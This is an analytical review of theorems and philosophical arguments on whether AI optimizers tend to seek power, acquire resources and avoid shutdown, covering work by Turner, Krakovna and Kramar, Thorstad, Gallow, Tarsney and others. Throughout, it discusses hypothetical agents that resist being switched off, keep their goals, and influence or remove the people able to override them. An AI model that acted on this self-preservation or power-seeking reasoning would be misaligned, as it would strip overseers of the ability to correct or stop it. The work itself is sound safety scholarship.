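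Thorstad's remaining objections concern the agent's mind. He thinks the model makes the agent wise enough to overpower humanity yet too simple to grasp why it shouldn't, and he cites evidence that existing AI systems can already reproduce many human moral judgments. This is a good reason to doubt that a highly capable system would be ignorant of people, but a weaker reason to think it would give them any weight. As Thorstad allows, a system can understand a moral judgment without acting on it. If a system really is ignorant of people, it may be unable to seize what they own. The model can't settle whether it could, because it simply gives the agent a list of what each action yields.

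### Goals that mention some things and omit others

Giving the human region a large weight helps only if the designers can write down everything that matters there. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) modeled the case where they can't. The state of the world, *s*, is a list of attributes, and people's utility increases with each one. A single constraint, *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, limits which states are possible, and *C* rises whenever any attribute rises. Each attribute also has a minimum value. A robot maximizes a *proxy*, a goal that includes only some of the attributes.

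They prove that if the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out is at its minimum in that state. If one were higher, the robot could lower it slightly, which would free some room under the constraint, and use that room to raise an attribute the proxy includes. This would increase the proxy, so the state wouldn't be final.

The theorem gives conditions under which Russell's remark about extreme values holds. The shared constraint makes every attribute compete with every other, as the farm and the town compete for water from one river. The theorem doesn't apply to attributes that don't compete in this way. The robot need not represent the unmentioned attributes, but it has to reach the states where the proxy is highest, so in practice it would need to represent the shared resource, in this case the water.

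Driving an attribute to its minimum doesn't always leave people worse off overall. Neth (2026) gives an example in *Against Proxy Optimization* with two attributes, happiness *x* and beauty *y*. Neither can fall below zero, the constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and true utility is *x* + *y*. The best possible state has both at about 3.32, for a utility of about 6.64. A robot that maximizes only *x* ends with *x* at about 4.25 and *y* at zero. If both attributes started at 3, utility falls from 6 to about 4.25. If both started at 2, utility rises from 4 to about 4.25, so people are slightly better off despite losing all the beauty.

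Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives conditions under which optimization can lower utility by an arbitrarily large amount. It concerns the set of states that satisfy *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and have at least a given level of utility, ignoring the floors. If this set is *compact* (closed and bounded) for every level of utility, then optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually lowers utility below any given level, provided the floor of an unmentioned attribute is low enough. The converse also holds. Neth's example satisfies the compactness condition, so only the floor at zero limits the damage. If the floor for beauty is lowered to −2, the robot finishes at a utility of about 2.3, which is worse than either starting point.

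Neth considers compactness too weak, because it doesn't guarantee any loss unless a floor is low enough. He also considers it too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a lower limit, and there may well be a limit to how bad things can get. He proposes a condition he calls Actual Balance, which holds when some unmentioned attribute is above its floor today and every possible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than today. If this condition holds, the result about floors implies that a robot that settles on a final state must leave people worse off than they started.

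Actual Balance fits human extinction better than compactness does. If the omitted attribute is the number of people alive, Actual Balance requires only that every possible world without people is worse than the present one, which most people would accept. The assumptions that are harder to accept are that people's survival competes with the robot's goal for resources, and that the robot optimizes to the limit. Neth notes that the theorems do not show how quickly extinction would happen.

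### Remedies and their assumptions

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest having the robot hold every unmentioned attribute fixed. The designers can then choose a proxy that matches true utility while those attributes stay fixed, so raising the proxy also raises true utility. They acknowledge that this is hard when the attributes are numerous and unknown. A robot that doesn't represent an attribute can't deliberately hold it fixed, although it might protect the attribute by leaving its surroundings unchanged.

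Another remedy is to let people replace the proxy at regular intervals. This doesn't help against a worst-case robot, which might destroy a great deal of an unmentioned attribute for a minute gain in the proxy. The only safe instruction is then to switch it off at once. So Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume the robot is *efficient*, meaning that it never sacrifices an attribute without putting the freed resources into the proxy. People should then choose the attributes with the highest *sensitivity*, the extra utility gained per unit of the constraint used up:

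(∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) / (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ).

In Neth's example, suppose *x* starts at 2 and *y* at 4, which together use everything the constraint allows. The sensitivity of *x* is four times that of *y*, so an efficient robot told to raise *x* at first increases utility from 6 to 6.64, where the two sensitivities are equal. If nobody intervenes, the robot continues until utility falls to 4.25. The method therefore requires a robot that is slow compared with the people checking on it and doesn't stop them from changing its goal.

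Combining the two remedies gives the strongest guarantee. At each step, people mention only the most and least sensitive attributes, and the robot holds the rest fixed. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the world then converges to the best possible state, under some further assumptions about the shapes of *U* and *C*. Neth objects that calculating sensitivities requires people to measure true utility, when they usually use a proxy because true utility is hard to measure. He suggests stopping whenever things get worse, which requires less information but still fails if the damage shows up late or the system prevents people from switching it off.

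Including every attribute in the goal isn't enough either. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that rise with everything people value but trade these things off at the wrong rate. In one example, an agent running a restaurant values both the number of meals and the customers' satisfaction, yet it may sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals. The paper proves that whenever the frontier of efficient trade-offs includes a point people would rate very badly, optimizing some proxy of this kind leads to that point. The proof doesn't establish how often training would produce such a proxy. An agent with one isn't indifferent to people, since its score still rises when they do better, but it gives them too little weight, like the planner whose bonus for sparing the town was worth only five crates.

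In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) consider a highly capable agent with a fixed goal that depends only on outcomes, and prove a lower bound on the number of bits its designers must supply to make that goal safe. The bound is roughly the information needed to pick out one safe outcome, multiplied by the number of safe outcomes the designers would have to list before reaching one the agent can bring about. Marklund and colleagues suggest this could come to millions or billions of terabytes for a coding agent.

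The bound depends on the strong assumption that learning whether one outcome is good reveals nothing about any other. Marklund and colleagues relax this by grouping outcomes that are equally good, but learning about one group still reveals nothing about the others. Human preferences are much more regular than this. For example, designers can rule out an enormous number of outcomes at once with the words "everyone is dead", if they can get the system to apply them correctly.

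They propose limiting the agent's optimization by penalizing departures from a harmless default policy. They prove that, under a mild condition, pursuing even a goal that contains very little information can do better than the default if the limit is right. Too much optimization brings back the catastrophe, and the proof doesn't include a way to find the right limit for a real system.

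## Theorems that most goals favour keeping options open

Omohundro expected resources to help with "almost all goals", and testing that claim requires a way to count goals. The regional model doesn't provide one, because each of its theorems starts from a single utility function. Alexander Turner, then at Oregon State University, developed a way to count goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2021) that in environments with certain symmetries, most goals make it optimal to keep a range of options available, though resources don't appear in the theorems.

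### One end on the left, three on the right

The theorems concern an agent in a finite *Markov decision process*, which consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a rule that gives the probability of each next state based only on the current state and action. The agent always knows which state it is in. A *policy* assigns an action to every state.

In an example process with six states, the agent starts at a fork. If it goes left, it switches off forever. If it goes right, it enters a hall, and from there it can go into room X, Y or Z, where it also stays forever.

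In this setting, a goal is a *reward function*, which attaches a number *R*(*s*) to each state *s*. The agent collects that number at every time step it spends there. Each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount rate γ, which works like the yearly factor *d* for the agent launching probes, so an agent with γ close to 1 is patient. An agent that goes left collects a total of

*R*(fork) + γ*R*(off)/(1 − γ),

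and one that goes right and ends in room X collects

*R*(fork) + γ*R*(hall) + γ²*R*(X)/(1 − γ).

Let *M* be the largest of the three rooms' rewards. After cancelling what the two totals share, going right is better exactly when

(1 − γ)*R*(hall) + γ*M* > *R*(off).

For a very patient agent the hall hardly matters, and the choice depends on whether *M* is larger than *R*(off).

Any six different rewards can be assigned to the six states in 720 ways, each giving a different reward function. Among the four states where the agent can end up, "off" has the highest reward in 180 of these functions, and one of the rooms does in the other 540. A sufficiently patient agent therefore goes right for three quarters of the reward functions. A very impatient agent compares only the hall with "off", so it goes right for half of them.

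### Power, and what "most" means

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average ability to achieve a range of goals from it. Let *V*(*s*, γ) be the largest discounted total the agent can collect starting from *s*. Then

Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) · E[*V*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)],

where E is the average over reward functions drawn from some chosen distribution. The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in *s* and can't do anything about that. The fraction at the front keeps the result finite, since the totals grow without limit as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely, being off has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. The hall has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

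These figures depend on the distribution. If every goal in it rewards only being off, then "off" is the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues therefore compare states without settling on one distribution. They take any distribution of rewards, or any single reward function, and list every version of it that can be made by reassigning the same rewards among the states. One state has at least as much power as another "for most" distributions if, in every such list, at least as many versions favour it as favour the other. Each version counts equally, however unlikely anyone is to build an agent with that goal. A tie also satisfies the definition, so "most" can mean exactly half.

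The theorem about power compares the options at two states, *s* and *s*′. An option records how often the agent visits each state under some policy, with later visits discounted. Suppose a relabelling that only swaps pairs of states turns every option at *s*′ into an option at *s*, except perhaps those that no goal makes uniquely best. Then *s* has at least as much power as *s*′ for most distributions, at every discount rate.

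Their main theorem about behaviour concerns agents that maximize average reward over an unlimited future, the limiting case of patience. Let *D* and *D*′ be two sets of long-run outcomes the agent can reach, where an outcome is the share of time it ends up spending in each state. The theorem has two conditions:

- *D* contains a relabelled copy of *D*′.
- The outcomes in *D* and *D*′ have no states in common with any other reachable outcome that could be uniquely best.

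If both conditions hold, an optimal agent ends up in *D* rather than *D*′ for most reward functions. At the fork, *D* contains the three rooms and *D*′ contains only "off", and swapping "off" with X gives the required copy of *D*′. Turner and colleagues also prove a version for every discount rate, but it requires the paths to match as well as the destinations. The fork doesn't meet this requirement because "off" is one step away and the rooms are two steps away.

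Models of this kind often represent shutdown as a state the agent can't leave. The theorem implies that optimal agents tend to avoid shutdown whenever they could settle in several other states. In Pac-Man, for example, a player about to meet a ghost on the left can reach thousands of long-run outcomes by going another way, so most reward functions favour staying alive.

The theorem covers where the agent ends up but not how it gets there. A robot will tend not to idle forever in one spot, but it may well pass through that spot. An optimal agent also doesn't always move towards power. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one move leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and another to a state with a power of 2/3. The move to the less powerful state is optimal for two thirds of random reward functions, because the other move is usually a detour.

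None of these states includes a person. Even in the fork example, the agent turns itself off by going left, rather than being turned off by someone. The theorems therefore apply whether or not the optimizer knows about people, but they don't establish what happens to people, since Room X could be a world where everyone is dead or one where everyone is fine.

### Agents that fall short of the best policy

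Real systems seldom find the best policy, so Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, replace optimality with a weaker property. They describe a decision-maker as a function that takes some setting, such as a list of rewards, and returns the probability of each outcome. It is *retargetable* from outcomes *A* to outcomes *B* if permuting any setting that makes it favour *A* can make it favour *B*. If *n* different permutations do this, and they always produce different settings that the model allows, then at least *n* times as many settings favour *B* as favour *A*. The proof matches each setting that favours *A* with *n* settings that favour *B*, and no two settings that favour *A* share a match.

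"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" gives the example of a Pac-Man who can die, eat a cherry or eat an apple. The values 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these outcomes in six ways. Death is best in two of them and a fruit is best in four. A decision-maker that ignores the values and picks an outcome at random also favours fruit, choosing it two-thirds of the time. The theorem doesn't apply to a program that always picks death, because it isn't retargetable, meaning that changing the values never makes it choose a fruit.

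The result depends heavily on whether the settings attach rewards to outcomes, which favours survival, or to individual moves. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible first moves. Suppose that every move except climbing down a ladder is fatal. A program that gives each move a different reward and takes the move with the highest will choose a fatal one in four fifths of the possible orderings of the rewards.

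Retargetability also depends on the learning algorithm's ability. DQN explores too poorly to get out of the game's first room, so changing the rewards can't retarget it to the rest of the temple. Go-Explore, a later algorithm, explores much more widely. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced training will therefore tend to produce agents that seek power in the real world. They exclude from this claim agents aligned with human interests and agents that are retargetable only over actions. They also don't see how to apply the theorem to partially observable processes with infinitely many states.

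### Agents after training

An agent's training narrows down the goals it could have, so counting all possible goals may be misleading. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) counts only the goals in the *training-compatible goal set*, which contains every reward function for which the trained agent's actions are optimal in the states it visited during training. For example, if an agent trains on levels of the game CoinRun where the coin is always at the end, its behaviour fits both the goal of reaching the coin and the goal of reaching the end of the level.

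Krakovna and Kramar then put the agent in a new state where it can shut down or carry on, and from which it can't reach any state it saw in training. Its training doesn't constrain the rewards of the states ahead, so permuting those rewards always gives another goal compatible with its training. The agent collects the shutdown reward only once, but it can keep returning to a *recurrent* state and collect that state's reward many times. If shutdown is optimal, swapping its reward with that of a recurrent state makes carrying on better, as long as the agent is patient enough for its discounted visits to that state to add up to more than one. If *n* recurrent states meet this condition, at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the compatible goals favour avoiding shutdown. With three such states, this is again three quarters.

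The proof rests on several assumptions, which Krakovna and Kramar list:

- The agent learns a goal at all.
- Training selects that goal at random from the compatible set.
- The states and actions are finite in number.
- No reward is negative.
- The discount rate is high.
- The agent can't get back to any state from its training.

The assumption about negative rewards is more important than it looks. If every state has a reward of −1, the agent receives −1 once if it shuts down and −1 at every step if it carries on, so it does better by shutting down. Critics have the most reason to attack the assumption of a random goal.

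### From keeping options to taking resources

Optimal policies that avoid shutdown would not necessarily strip the Earth of its resources. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that when γ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources to the detriment of other agents. They acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand whether, when or why policies that seek power tend to disempower others.

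Suppose the planner in the valley can settle on any of 15 permanent layouts, of which three leave the town standing and 12 use its land. If the layouts all have different rewards, ordered at random, a patient planner clears the town in four fifths of the orderings. The conjecture holds here because the land is a resource in the sense that using it makes more layouts possible.

However, the answer comes entirely from the numbers 3 and 12, which depend on how finely the model divides up the world. A planner that knows nothing about people represents a standing town as ten plots of brick, and there may be very few ways to arrange the valley around it. A planner that knows about the residents might distinguish thousands of outcomes in which they are alive, one for each thing it could get them to build or do. The same theorem would then favour sparing the town. Only outcomes the planner can bring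 about count, so variety in the residents' lives that it can't influence makes no difference. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow's related point that disempowering people may close off options by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

Keeping options open can also delay destruction. Turner and colleagues note that optimal policies tend to avoid immediately breaking a vase, since a broken vase leaves fewer options. Clearing a town is also hard to undo, so a planner that hasn't started still has all 15 layouts available. This protects the town only until the planner commits to a layout. However, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) argues that options often can't be ranked by power without knowing the goals.

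Thorstad also thinks the conjecture has the argument in the wrong order. An agent's resistance to shutdown explains why people might fail to stop it if it is already set on disempowering humanity, but not why it would want to disempower anyone, unless it thinks it must do so to stay on. Power in the theorems' sense is being well placed to achieve one's goals, which also benefits an agent that wants to save the whales. He adds that an agent can value options without valuing them enough to cause a catastrophe. This last point has little force against an optimizer indifferent to people, but the objection about order still applies, since the theorems don't show that such an optimizer needs anything people have.

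### Dreamland

If agents avoid shutdown because it is a single state, designers could offer them many harmless states instead. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a network of states that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Each state is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

Suppose Dreamland replaces "off" at the fork and has 30 states, any of which the agent can stay in. Then 30 of the 33 places the agent can end up are on the left, so a patient agent goes left for ten elevenths of the orderings. Designers could bring that fraction as close to one as they liked by making Dreamland larger.

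Thorstad presents this as a dilemma. If most agents would enter Dreamland, the danger has an easy technical fix. If a sophisticated agent would instead notice that the ways of counting sheep are much alike and value them about equally, the number of states doesn't predict what it will do. Then the fact that shutdown is only one state doesn't predict much either.

The easy fix isn't very plausible, because a planner that scores outcomes by the number of crates of ball bearings gets no crates in Dreamland, however many states Dreamland has.

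A better reply is to count the features that goals depend on, rather than counting states. Turner and Tadepalli do something like this in part of their analysis of Montezuma's Revenge, where the reward depends on which items the player ends up holding. They swap only the values assigned to four kinds of item (keys, swords, torches and amulets). Swapping the values of a key and a sword can be enough to make the player leave the first room. Adding a thousand empty rooms would not change the count. Under this count, Dreamland would carry about as much weight as a single "off" state, while the world outside would keep whatever advantage its variety gives it.

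This reply saves the counting argument from Dreamland but makes the result less general, because applying it now requires knowing which features an agent's goals depend on. The original theorems had seemed to make that knowledge unnecessary.

### What permuted goals say about an actual agent

Thorstad objects more broadly that an agent acts on the goal it has, whatever permutations of that goal would favour. He supposes that he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers describes somebody who likes robbing old ladies and hates helping them. Such people may exist, but Thorstad doubts that he could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options greatly increases the number of permutations that favour crime without making him much more likely to commit one. Similarly, he argues, an agent that prefers shutdown to harming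 people need not be lucky to have that preference, even if nearly all permutations of its rewards would reverse it.

Turner and colleagues partly anticipated this. They wrote that, under their conditions, we should expect an arbitrary reward function to favour power only when we have no other information, and that designers usually try to specify a good one. They answered that designers may find it hard to specify a reward function that does not favour power.

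The result for trained agents goes somewhat further, because the permuted goals all fit the same training, so the agent might actually have learned any of them. But fitting the training equally well doesn't make them equally likely. A person who has learned not to rob people in one town is unlikely to want to rob them in the next. If training generalizes to new situations in anything like this way, it will make some of the compatible goals far more probable than others, and Krakovna and Kramar assume that it doesn't.

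*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) offers another reply, arguing that training would reinforce goals that motivate power-seeking. This reply doesn't rely on counting. A system with misaligned goals would behave well while it expected its supervisors to penalize bad behaviour, and the high rewards it earned would strengthen those goals. If this is right, dangerous goals could be common among trained agents even if they were rare among possible agents. But the argument requires a system that can predict its supervisors' reactions, so it doesn't apply to an optimizer that doesn't know about people.

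Thorstad's objection also changes for such an optimizer. He expects a highly capable agent to learn enough about morality that it would rather shut itself down than disempower humanity, but a system with no representation of the old lady can't learn that robbing her is wrong. Even so, its goal isn't chosen at random. The planner in the valley scores crates because a company wanted crates, regardless of what it would do if its rewards were reordered.

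Turner has since criticized the use of the theorems. In a 2022 thesis, Turner still concluded that because most agent goals conflict with people's, an intelligent agent would very probably resist correction. In May 2023, Turner added a note to *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an earlier post presenting the work, and called it "beautiful, correct in its narrow technical claims, and practically irrelevant to alignment".

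The complaint is that the theorems treat a reward function as the agent's goal, whereas in practice developers use rewards to adjust a neural network during training. This doesn't ensure that the network will maximize reward in new situations, as Turner and Tadepalli explain in a footnote, so permuting the reward function may not permute what the trained agent pursues. Turner's note describes the 2022 paper as more realistic on this point, but that paper only speculates that different rewards would train different goals into an agent. The complaint applies much less to a program that explicitly searches for the highest-scoring plan, like the planner in the valley, because such a program does maximize its score.

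## The case that useful resources need not be pursued to catastrophe

Even a flawless proof that resources help with most goals would leave open whether agents would go after them, and how far they would go. Thorstad therefore splits instrumental convergence into three claims of increasing strength:

- *Goal Realization*: there are things, such as money or energy, that would improve an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
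- *Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
- *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit*: a wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

Bostrom defines instrumental convergence so that Goal Pursuit follows from Goal Realization. Thorstad thinks Goal Pursuit needs a separate argument, because an agent usually has several goals and won't sacrifice all the others to one of them. He has plenty of uses for money, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires a further argument about degree. Most people want a salary, far fewer rob banks, and almost nobody tries to take over the world, partly, Thorstad thinks, because most people find the prospect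 unappealing.

An optimizer indifferent to people lacks the scruples that stop Thorstad in his bank example, so the example bears mainly on how often anyone will build such an optimizer. He expects small errors in AI systems' goals to be common, such as placing slightly too much value on people drinking green tea, but these wouldn't lead to catastrophe. He describes two kinds of error that could. In *catastrophic underweighting*, the system counts the disempowerment of humanity as far less bad than it should. In *rapid swamping*, the system could achieve so much of some other goal that this outweighs the value it places on people. The valley planner with a bonus of only five crates for sparing the town is an example of underweighting. With a bonus of 20 crates, the planner would spare the town if its land yielded 12 crates, but not if new machinery raised the yield to 30, which would be an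 example of swamping.

### What it costs to get more

Some objections apply even to a system with no scruples. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, also distinguishes what would be useful to have from what it is rational to pursue, but he emphasizes the drawbacks of the pursuit. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money, and he might well fail. Or suppose a machine's only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Stockpiling energy or inventing new technology would only delay the delivery, so the machine has reason to leave people's resources alone even if it doesn't care about people.

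One reply is that a superintelligence would acquire resources so easily that the downsides would hardly matter. Gallow objects that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so nobody can call the downsides small without assuming something about the agent's desires. An agent that wants to calculate digits of pi might prefer to keep calculating rather than stop to repurpose humanity's atoms. Gallow's objection seems right about what an agent minds giving up, but less so about physical inputs. Better machines reduce the energy needed to dig a pit regardless of what the digger wants, and Bostrom's argument about mature technology was about inputs of this kind.

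### Desires drawn at random

For the sake of argument, Gallow grants that a superintelligent agent will have desires and that they will be a random sample of all possible desires. He calls the agent Sia. Her desires assign a number to every way the world could turn out, and he draws those numbers under three conditions:

- The expected number is the same for every world.
- The probabilities for each world are symmetrical around that expected number.
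- The number for one world reveals nothing about the number for any other.

Under these conditions, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer sparing a town as to prefer clearing it. Any set of desires that favours clearing the town can be reversed by reflecting each world's value about the common average, so that a world three points above the average moves to three points below. The reflected desires are just as probable as the originals, and they favour sparing the town. The same reasoning works for any two options in any one-off decision, so random desires give no general preference for more resources over fewer.

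Biases appear once there are three or more options. Suppose the numbers follow the same bell curve for every world, and let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on be the probabilities Sia assigns to an act's possible outcomes. From the outside, the spread in how much she might value the act is proportional to

√(*p*₁² + *p*₂² + …).

The standard deviation of an act's expected utility is 1 if its outcome is certain and 1/2 if it has four equally likely outcomes. If Sia must choose between two certain acts and one uncertain act, with no outcomes in common, she picks each certain act about 36% of the time and the uncertain one about 28%. An average over four outcomes is usually middling, so the uncertain act ranks first or last less often. Sia is therefore biased towards acts that leave less to chance.

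Gallow sees no reason to think that gathering resources generally leaves less to chance. He grants that a world without people might be more predictable, but the outcome of trying to get rid of them depends on how they respond. However, the probabilities in the formula are the agent's own. A system ignorant of people wouldn't include their response in its calculation, so it might judge clearing a town to be as predictable as clearing a meadow.

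He finds two other biases, both in decisions with several stages. One is towards Sia keeping her present desires. Suppose that if she keeps them, she can later choose either of two prizes, but if she changes them, she will certainly take the first. She would then be comparing the better of two outcomes with a single outcome. If all three values come from the same distribution, keeping her desires is the better option two times in three.

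The other bias is towards options that allow more choices later. If the agent sees ten prizes one at a time and must stop at the first it takes, it passes up the first prize nine times in ten, because some later prize is probably better. Turner and colleagues found much the same bias. Gallow denies that it amounts to self-preservation. In his example, Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she survives, face the same choice again. Playing allows more choices, so if Sia's desires are random, she is biased towards playing, even though it could kill her.

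None of the three biases is towards acquiring resources as such. Gallow also warns against confusing "more likely" with "likely". A person asked for a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either. He concludes that the biases only weakly support Bostrom's fear of catastrophe.

His result undercuts any argument that starts from complete ignorance of what an AI will want. It is much less reassuring once we know something about the goal. A planner that scores crates violates the third condition, because anyone who learns that it prefers 109 crates to 108 has a good idea of how it will rate 120. With random desires, it would be equally likely to choose the layout with 108 crates or the one with 120, but this planner always chooses 120. Gallow notes at the outset that a system trained for a task is more likely to want to perform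 that task than to want something arbitrary, and sets the point aside. Such a tendency may reduce the danger from an assistant told to be helpful, but it increases the danger from a program told to produce as much as possible.

### Extreme resources and moderate ones

Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, finds a gap in the idea that resources "promote" an agent's goals. On the usual account, an act promotes a goal if it makes the goal more probable than some baseline. Doing nothing is the obvious baseline, but it gives the wrong answer for a job applicant who will get the post only if he does nothing at all. Doing nothing clearly promotes his goal, yet it can't make success more probable than doing nothing does. After rejecting two other baselines, Sharadin settles on a comparison between particular acts. Doing *A* rather than *B* promotes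 a goal *G* if

P(*G* | *A*) > P(*G* | *B*).

A harmless claim that one act would serve someone's goals better than another can sound alarming if the second act is left out. For example, whatever a man called Brett wants, he is more likely to get it by cooking and eating people than by cooking and eating poison. This is a reason to stay away from Brett only if he is likely to face that choice.

Sharadin thinks the argument about resources has the same flaw. Almost any agent does better with extreme resources than with none, but agents will rarely have to choose between only those two. The claim that would support alarm is that almost any agent does better with extreme resources than with moderate ones, and Sharadin considers it false. Someone who wants to buy a stick of gum at the corner store right now is just as likely to succeed with one dollar as with a million. Someone who wants to belong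 to the middle class would fail with a million times too much money. If moderate resources are enough for most goals, society could remove the incentive to acquire more by guaranteeing every agent a basic income, though Sharadin offers this to illustrate the argument's weakness, not as a safety plan.

The gum example has a fixed threshold for success, and so does the planner that needs only 100 crates and can make them without the town's land. A planner that wants as many crates as possible has no such threshold. Even if it were guaranteed the 90 plots, the other ten would still be worth 12 crates. Sharadin also considers accounts of promotion based on how closely the world fits a goal, which can be a matter of degree, and argues that the general argument fails on these accounts too. Even so, this particular planner would do better by taking the last ten plots than by settling for moderate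 resources, which is the dangerous result.

It therefore matters how many goals are like the gum and how many are like the crates. Sharadin is right that nobody has shown that most of a superintelligent agent's goals would need extreme resources. He adds that even where an agent has a reason to acquire them, the reason may be extremely weak. Competing reasons could then outweigh it. But an indifferent optimizer may have no reason to hold back except the effort involved, and even a weak reason is enough if the effort is small enough.

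### When near-absolute power is on offer

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney accepts more of the convergence thesis than Gallow or Sharadin does. On his definition, a position gives an agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of *lotteries*, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. He considers agents that have random preferences and maximize expected utility. He assumes that swapping the utilities of different outcomes never changes how probable a set of preferences is, that no pattern of preferences is ruled out in advance, and that the agent almost certainly doesn't value every outcome equally.

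How strongly an agent favors a position with wider options depends on what "wider" means, as two of Tarsney's results show. If one position offers every lottery that another does and at least one more, a random agent is more likely to choose the first, though the extra lottery may be of no use to it. If the first position extends the available lotteries in every direction, an agent that cares at all which outcome it gets can always use the extra options to shift a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. It therefore chooses the larger position with probability 1, and would even run some risk to get there. Money, energy and computing power may come close to extending an agent's options in every direction, although he admits that this takes a good deal of idealization.

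Real choices usually give up some possibilities in exchange for others, and then power may not predict anything. Take four possible outcomes and two positions:

- In the *veto* position, the agent can rule out one outcome, and the other three then have a probability of 1/3 each.
- In the *boost* position, the agent can raise one outcome to a probability of 1/2, and the other three then have a probability of 1/6 each.

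An agent satisfied with every outcome but one is certain to get what it wants with the veto, but has only a five-in-six chance with the boost. An agent satisfied with just one outcome has a one-in-three chance with the veto and a one-in-two chance with the boost. Which position a random agent prefers depends on how demanding such agents tend to be, and nobody can determine that from the two positions alone. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can avoid this problem without further information about the agents' preferences.

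The problem largely disappears when an agent has a good chance of gaining absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. No position is better for any expected-utility maximizer, and nearly absolute power is nearly as good. Tarsney expects such power to tempt most of these agents unless they already expect to do very well without it, or seeking it would mean giving up too much. In a world with many strong rivals, where even the most powerful agent can't come close to absolute power, instrumental convergence may have very little predictive value.

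An agent that can already get most of what it wants without force gains from taking the rest by force only if it is very likely to succeed. In the valley, leaving the town alone gives the planner 108 crates for certain. Suppose clearing the town gives 120 crates if it works, but if it fails, the residents switch the planner off and it produces none. Clearing the town then yields more on average only if the chance of success is above 90%, since 90% of 120 is 108. If the town held so much good land that leaving it alone yielded only 60 crates, any chance above 50% would be enough.

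That protection depends on the agent expecting people to fight back. A planner that doesn't know about people wouldn't foresee the switch, so it would treat success as almost certain and start digging. But it would also be poorly prepared for resistance, and the residents might have little trouble stopping it.

One agent can gain power without anyone else losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza together who are all so deferential that each could get any topping just by suggesting it, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly a contest when agents want different things and won't give way, as when the planner and the residents both need the same ten plots. Tarsney leaves open when, in general, seeking power means disempowering others. He also points out that a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough to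 worry about.

Clark (2026), in *The Veto Variable*, tries to avoid the question of random desires. If an agent treats its goal as settled and needs time to achieve it, any chance that people will override the goal lowers how much of it the agent can expect to achieve. The agent therefore has a reason to reduce that chance, whatever its goal is, as long as the goal doesn't itself depend on the welfare of the people in charge. But Clark concedes to Gallow that knowing the direction of an incentive without its size isn't enough to predict what the agent will do. It might comply, make itself indispensable, influence the people who can override it, or remove them, depending on what it would have to give up in each case. Most of these responses require the agent to know that people are there. The argument also doesn't apply to an agent that is unsure of its goal and regards being overridden as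 useful correction.

### What trained agents have done

The philosophers' arguments mostly concern ideal agents. Thorstad also discusses some real ones, including an agent that Rohin Shah and colleagues described in 2022. It was trained to harvest trees in environments where they were plentiful and learned to chop as fast as possible, which led it to deforest its world when it was placed in new environments.

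Suppose a forest has room for 110 trees, starts full, and each year grows one new tree for every ten left standing. Cutting ten trees a year leaves 100, which grow back to 110, so the forest supplies 300 trees over 30 years. Cutting everything in the first year supplies 110, and nothing grows back. An optimizer that understood this forest and wanted as much wood as possible over the 30 years would cut ten trees a year for 29 years and all 110 in the final year, for a total of 400. It would spare most of the forest for those 29 years, but only because the trees were still useful.

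So the tree-harvesting agent shows how a habit learned when a resource is abundant can destroy that resource once it becomes scarce. It is a poor example of instrumental convergence, which concerns means that really do help. Gallow's point about what an agent gives up to acquire resources offers little protection here, because a loss restrains an agent only if it affects the agent's choice of action. An agent that follows a policy of chopping as fast as possible doesn't slow down to avoid losing future trees.

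In another of Thorstad's examples, also from 2022, Lauro Langosco di Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys. The agent developed a goal of collecting keys alongside the goal of opening chests, and where keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. Keys had been useful only for opening chests, but the agent had come to pursue them for their own sake. Sharadin's contrast between moderate and extreme resources is not reassuring about such an agent, since it still has reason to collect keys after it has enough to open every chest.

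Thorstad grants that errors like these happen and that developers may fail to detect them, but he denies that any known example comes close to the scale that Catastrophic Goal Pursuit requires. Many of the examples involve very simple systems, and he expects such errors to become rarer as systems grow more capable and train in a wider range of environments.

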